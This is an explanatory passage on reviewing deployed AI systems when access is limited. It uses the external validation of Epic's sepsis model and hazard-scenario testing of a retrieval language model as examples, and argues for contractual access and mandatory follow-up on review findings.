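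Wong and colleagues had the second version's live scores and the patients' records, but they knew Epic's results only from a Microsoft Teams meeting. They could compare Epic's figures with their own but couldn't check how Epic had obtained them. They also couldn't test both versions silently side by side, because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

Testing is still useful when access is limited. Charnetzki (2025) develops six hazard scenarios for AI systems, using the case of a language model that retrieves documents for intelligence analysts. Each scenario comes with several test methods to suit different levels of access. A reviewer with limited access should also state which checks were impossible. For example, if the supplier of the refund assistant's model won't say whether it has changed the model since the test, the review should record the version as unconfirmed.

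The reviewer's access is best settled in the contract, before the supplier knows what the review will find. Even then, a critical review changes nothing unless someone is required to act on it. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model.
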